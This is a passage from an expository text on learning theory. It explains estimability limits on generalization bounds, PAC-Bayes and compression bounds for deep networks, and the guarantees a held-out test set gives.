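Gastpar and colleagues ask a more general question that does not depend on any particular proof technique, namely whether an estimator can approximate the population loss from the training set S of n examples and the learned function f. A hypothesis class H is (ε, δ, n)-estimable if some estimator comes within ε of the true loss with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the learning algorithm and whichever function in H labels the data. In the realizable case, a class is estimable if and only if it has a bound C(f, S) that is always tight.

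They proved that no class is estimable to much better than 1/8 when n is at most d/2. The proof compares two situations that the estimator cannot distinguish. In the earlier app, 500 training draws from 1,000 randomly labeled photographs leave about 607 photographs unseen.

1. In one situation, the learner happens to favor the true labeling and returns it whenever it fits the training set. Its population loss is 0.
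2. In the other, the learner picks at random among all the labelings that fit. Its loss is about 0.30.

Given the training set, the true labeling and the one picked at random are each equally likely to be any of the 2^607 labelings that fit. The pair (S, f) therefore has the same distribution in both situations, so the estimator can't distinguish them. If it always answers 0.15, it is off by 0.15 in both, and any other answer is further off in one of them. Ignoring a term that vanishes for large d, the general theorem gives an error of at least (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 at n = d/2. The failure affects about half of the combinations of learner and labeling in the proof.

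Gastpar and colleagues think this covers norm, margin and sharpness bounds, and so helps explain why Jiang and colleagues found none that worked everywhere. A margin bound for half-planes and their higher-dimensional versions shows the difficulty. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a learner that happens to output the true boundary has zero loss. But some training points lie very close to that boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

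### Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle it

An estimator might do better if it also had a complete description of the learning algorithm. It could then distinguish an algorithm with the correct answer built in from one that guesses. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns a rich enough part of H well in the overparameterized setting, no estimator can reliably estimate its error on every distribution, even with that description.

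A parity function, for example, selects some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the target is a parity function, a learner that returns a parity function has a loss of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose the inputs have three bits, and the learner prefers parity functions that ignore the first bit. It sees two examples, 110 and 011, both with label 1. Exactly two parity functions fit: one uses only the second bit, and the other uses the first and third. The learner returns the first function, whose loss is 0 if it is the true function and 1/2 if the other one is. The training set, the algorithm and the learned function are the same in both cases, so the estimator must give the same answer in both, and it is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

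This learner does well whenever its preference is right, but the estimator can't determine whether it is. If the learner had no preference and did badly on both functions, its loss would be easier to predict. The general proof follows the same steps with two groups of functions, one that the algorithm learns and one that it doesn't, whose training sets are often indistinguishable.

For parities of any number of bits k, with fewer than k examples, every estimator of the true error has some distribution on which it is off by at least 1/4 at least 14% of the time. With 11 possible labels instead of two, no estimator is guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true error more than about 60% of the time. This is close to the worst possible result, because a coin toss between the two possible losses is right half of the time.

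These theorems concern bounds that must be tight everywhere, so they don't show that a given bound is loose for SGD on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues say that how to interpret the theorems is open to debate. One could argue that their definition of the overparameterized setting doesn't fit the cases people care about, or that it's enough to check whether a bound is tight for the network at hand. Simple networks can represent parities, and SGD provably learns some of them with special architectures, but these cases are far from image classification. Gastpar and colleagues advise stating explicitly for which distributions a bound should be tight, or what the algorithm is assumed to be unable to learn.

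### PAC-Bayes bounds

The most successful bounds for image classifiers come from the PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester introduced in 1999. It concerns a randomized network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, one chooses another distribution over weights, the prior P. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

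L̂(Q) and L(Q) are the average training and population losses of the randomized network. The function on the left, kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), measures how different two error rates are. KL(Q‖P), on the right, measures how much information it takes to get from the prior P to Q. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. A weight adds little to KL(Q‖P) if Q leaves it almost as uncertain as P did, and Q can do this for every weight that has little effect on the network's answers.

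According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), John Langford and Rich Caruana first applied PAC-Bayes bounds to neural networks in 2002, using networks with two hidden units. They varied each weight to see how much noise it tolerated. This doesn't work for large networks, where almost any single weight can change without consequence.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead trained Q to minimize the bound. They started from weights found by ordinary SGD, then used SGD again to adjust the weights and the amount of noise on each one. On MNIST, with the ten digits grouped into two classes, they obtained error bounds between 16% and 22% for several networks, some with millions of weights. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more parameters than examples. A VC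 bound for MNIST is already vacuous if the first layer has 72 units.

A calculation with round numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the randomized network misclassifies 3% of 60,000 training images, KL(Q‖P) is 5,000, and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 0.084, and the largest population loss that satisfies the inequality is about 15%. A KL of 5,000 is about 7,200 bits, so the network could have a million weights and still have taken only that much information from the training set.

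The bounds are far from tight, since the error on a held-out test set was no more than about 3%. They also apply to the randomized network, not to the one SGD found, although Dziugaite and Roy suspect that the SGD solution generalizes partly because a large region of good weights surrounds it.

The theorem assumes only that the examples are independent and that P doesn't depend on them, but the bound is small only if further conditions hold. One condition, given by Gastpar and colleagues, is that with high probability SGD finds a flat minimum of the training loss not too far from its starting point. Whether it does depends on the data. If the labels are random and the two classes are equally common, the network's true error is 50%, so the bound must be vacuous.

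### Compression and larger image models

Compression bounds follow the same idea. The formula behind the token-level bounds for language models also works for image classifiers, with n as the number of images and S as the size of the compressed network in bits. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 for ResNet-50 would require compressing its 25 million weights to at most 37,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes.

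In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a small network enough to get the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. It limited the error to 96.5%, where guessing gives 99.9%. Three years later, Lotfi and colleagues reduced this to 93.5% and got a bound of 58.2% for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. When they used part of the training set to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound, the bounds fell to 40.9% for ImageNet and 16.6% for CIFAR-10.

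A prior chosen this way is legitimate, but it changes what the bound explains. Most of the learning may happen on data that the bound doesn't count, and the remaining examples serve much like a test set. Gastpar and colleagues make a similar criticism of several tight bounds in this family. We can't tell from these bounds which properties of the data and the algorithm made learning succeed.

In *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025), Thomas Chen and colleagues constructed weights with zero training loss directly, without gradient descent. They proved a bound on the test error that depends on how close the test inputs are to the training inputs, but not on the size of the network. The construction works only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 it would cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training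 images. It also doesn't cover the weights that SGD finds.

### A held-out test set

The most reliable guarantee is also the simplest. An engineer sets aside some examples, trains on the others, and counts the errors on the examples set aside. The trained network doesn't depend on them, so it counts as a single function fixed in advance. No union bound is necessary, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on n test examples is within

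√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the population loss. For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The Inception-type network had a test error of 14.25% on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 images, so its population loss is between about 12.9% and 15.6%. The size of the network makes no difference.

For small errors, the kl version of the inequality is tighter. If a network gets 1% of 10,000 test images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.4% on its population loss, and the kl version gives about 1.3%.

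The estimability theorems don't apply here, because the estimator now has examples that had no influence on f. In the app with 1,000 photographs, 20 newly drawn ones are enough to tell the two learners apart, because one makes no mistakes and the other has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all 20 right.

The guarantee weakens if engineers use the same test set to choose among networks. For 1,000 networks fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the union bound widens the margin of error from 0.014 to 0.023. If engineers adjust networks in response to earlier test scores, that calculation no longer holds. The test examples must also come from the same distribution as the data the network will be used on.

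A test set gives a guarantee for only one trained network. It can't predict the error of a larger network, or of the same network with twice as much data, before training. Gastpar and colleagues call it a post hoc measurement and contrast it with bounds such as the VC guarantee, which predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions and can guide the design of new algorithms. A test set accurately measures the Inception-type network's error after training on true or random labels, but it doesn't explain why SGD found a rule that works on new images when the labels were true and only memorized the training set when they were random.
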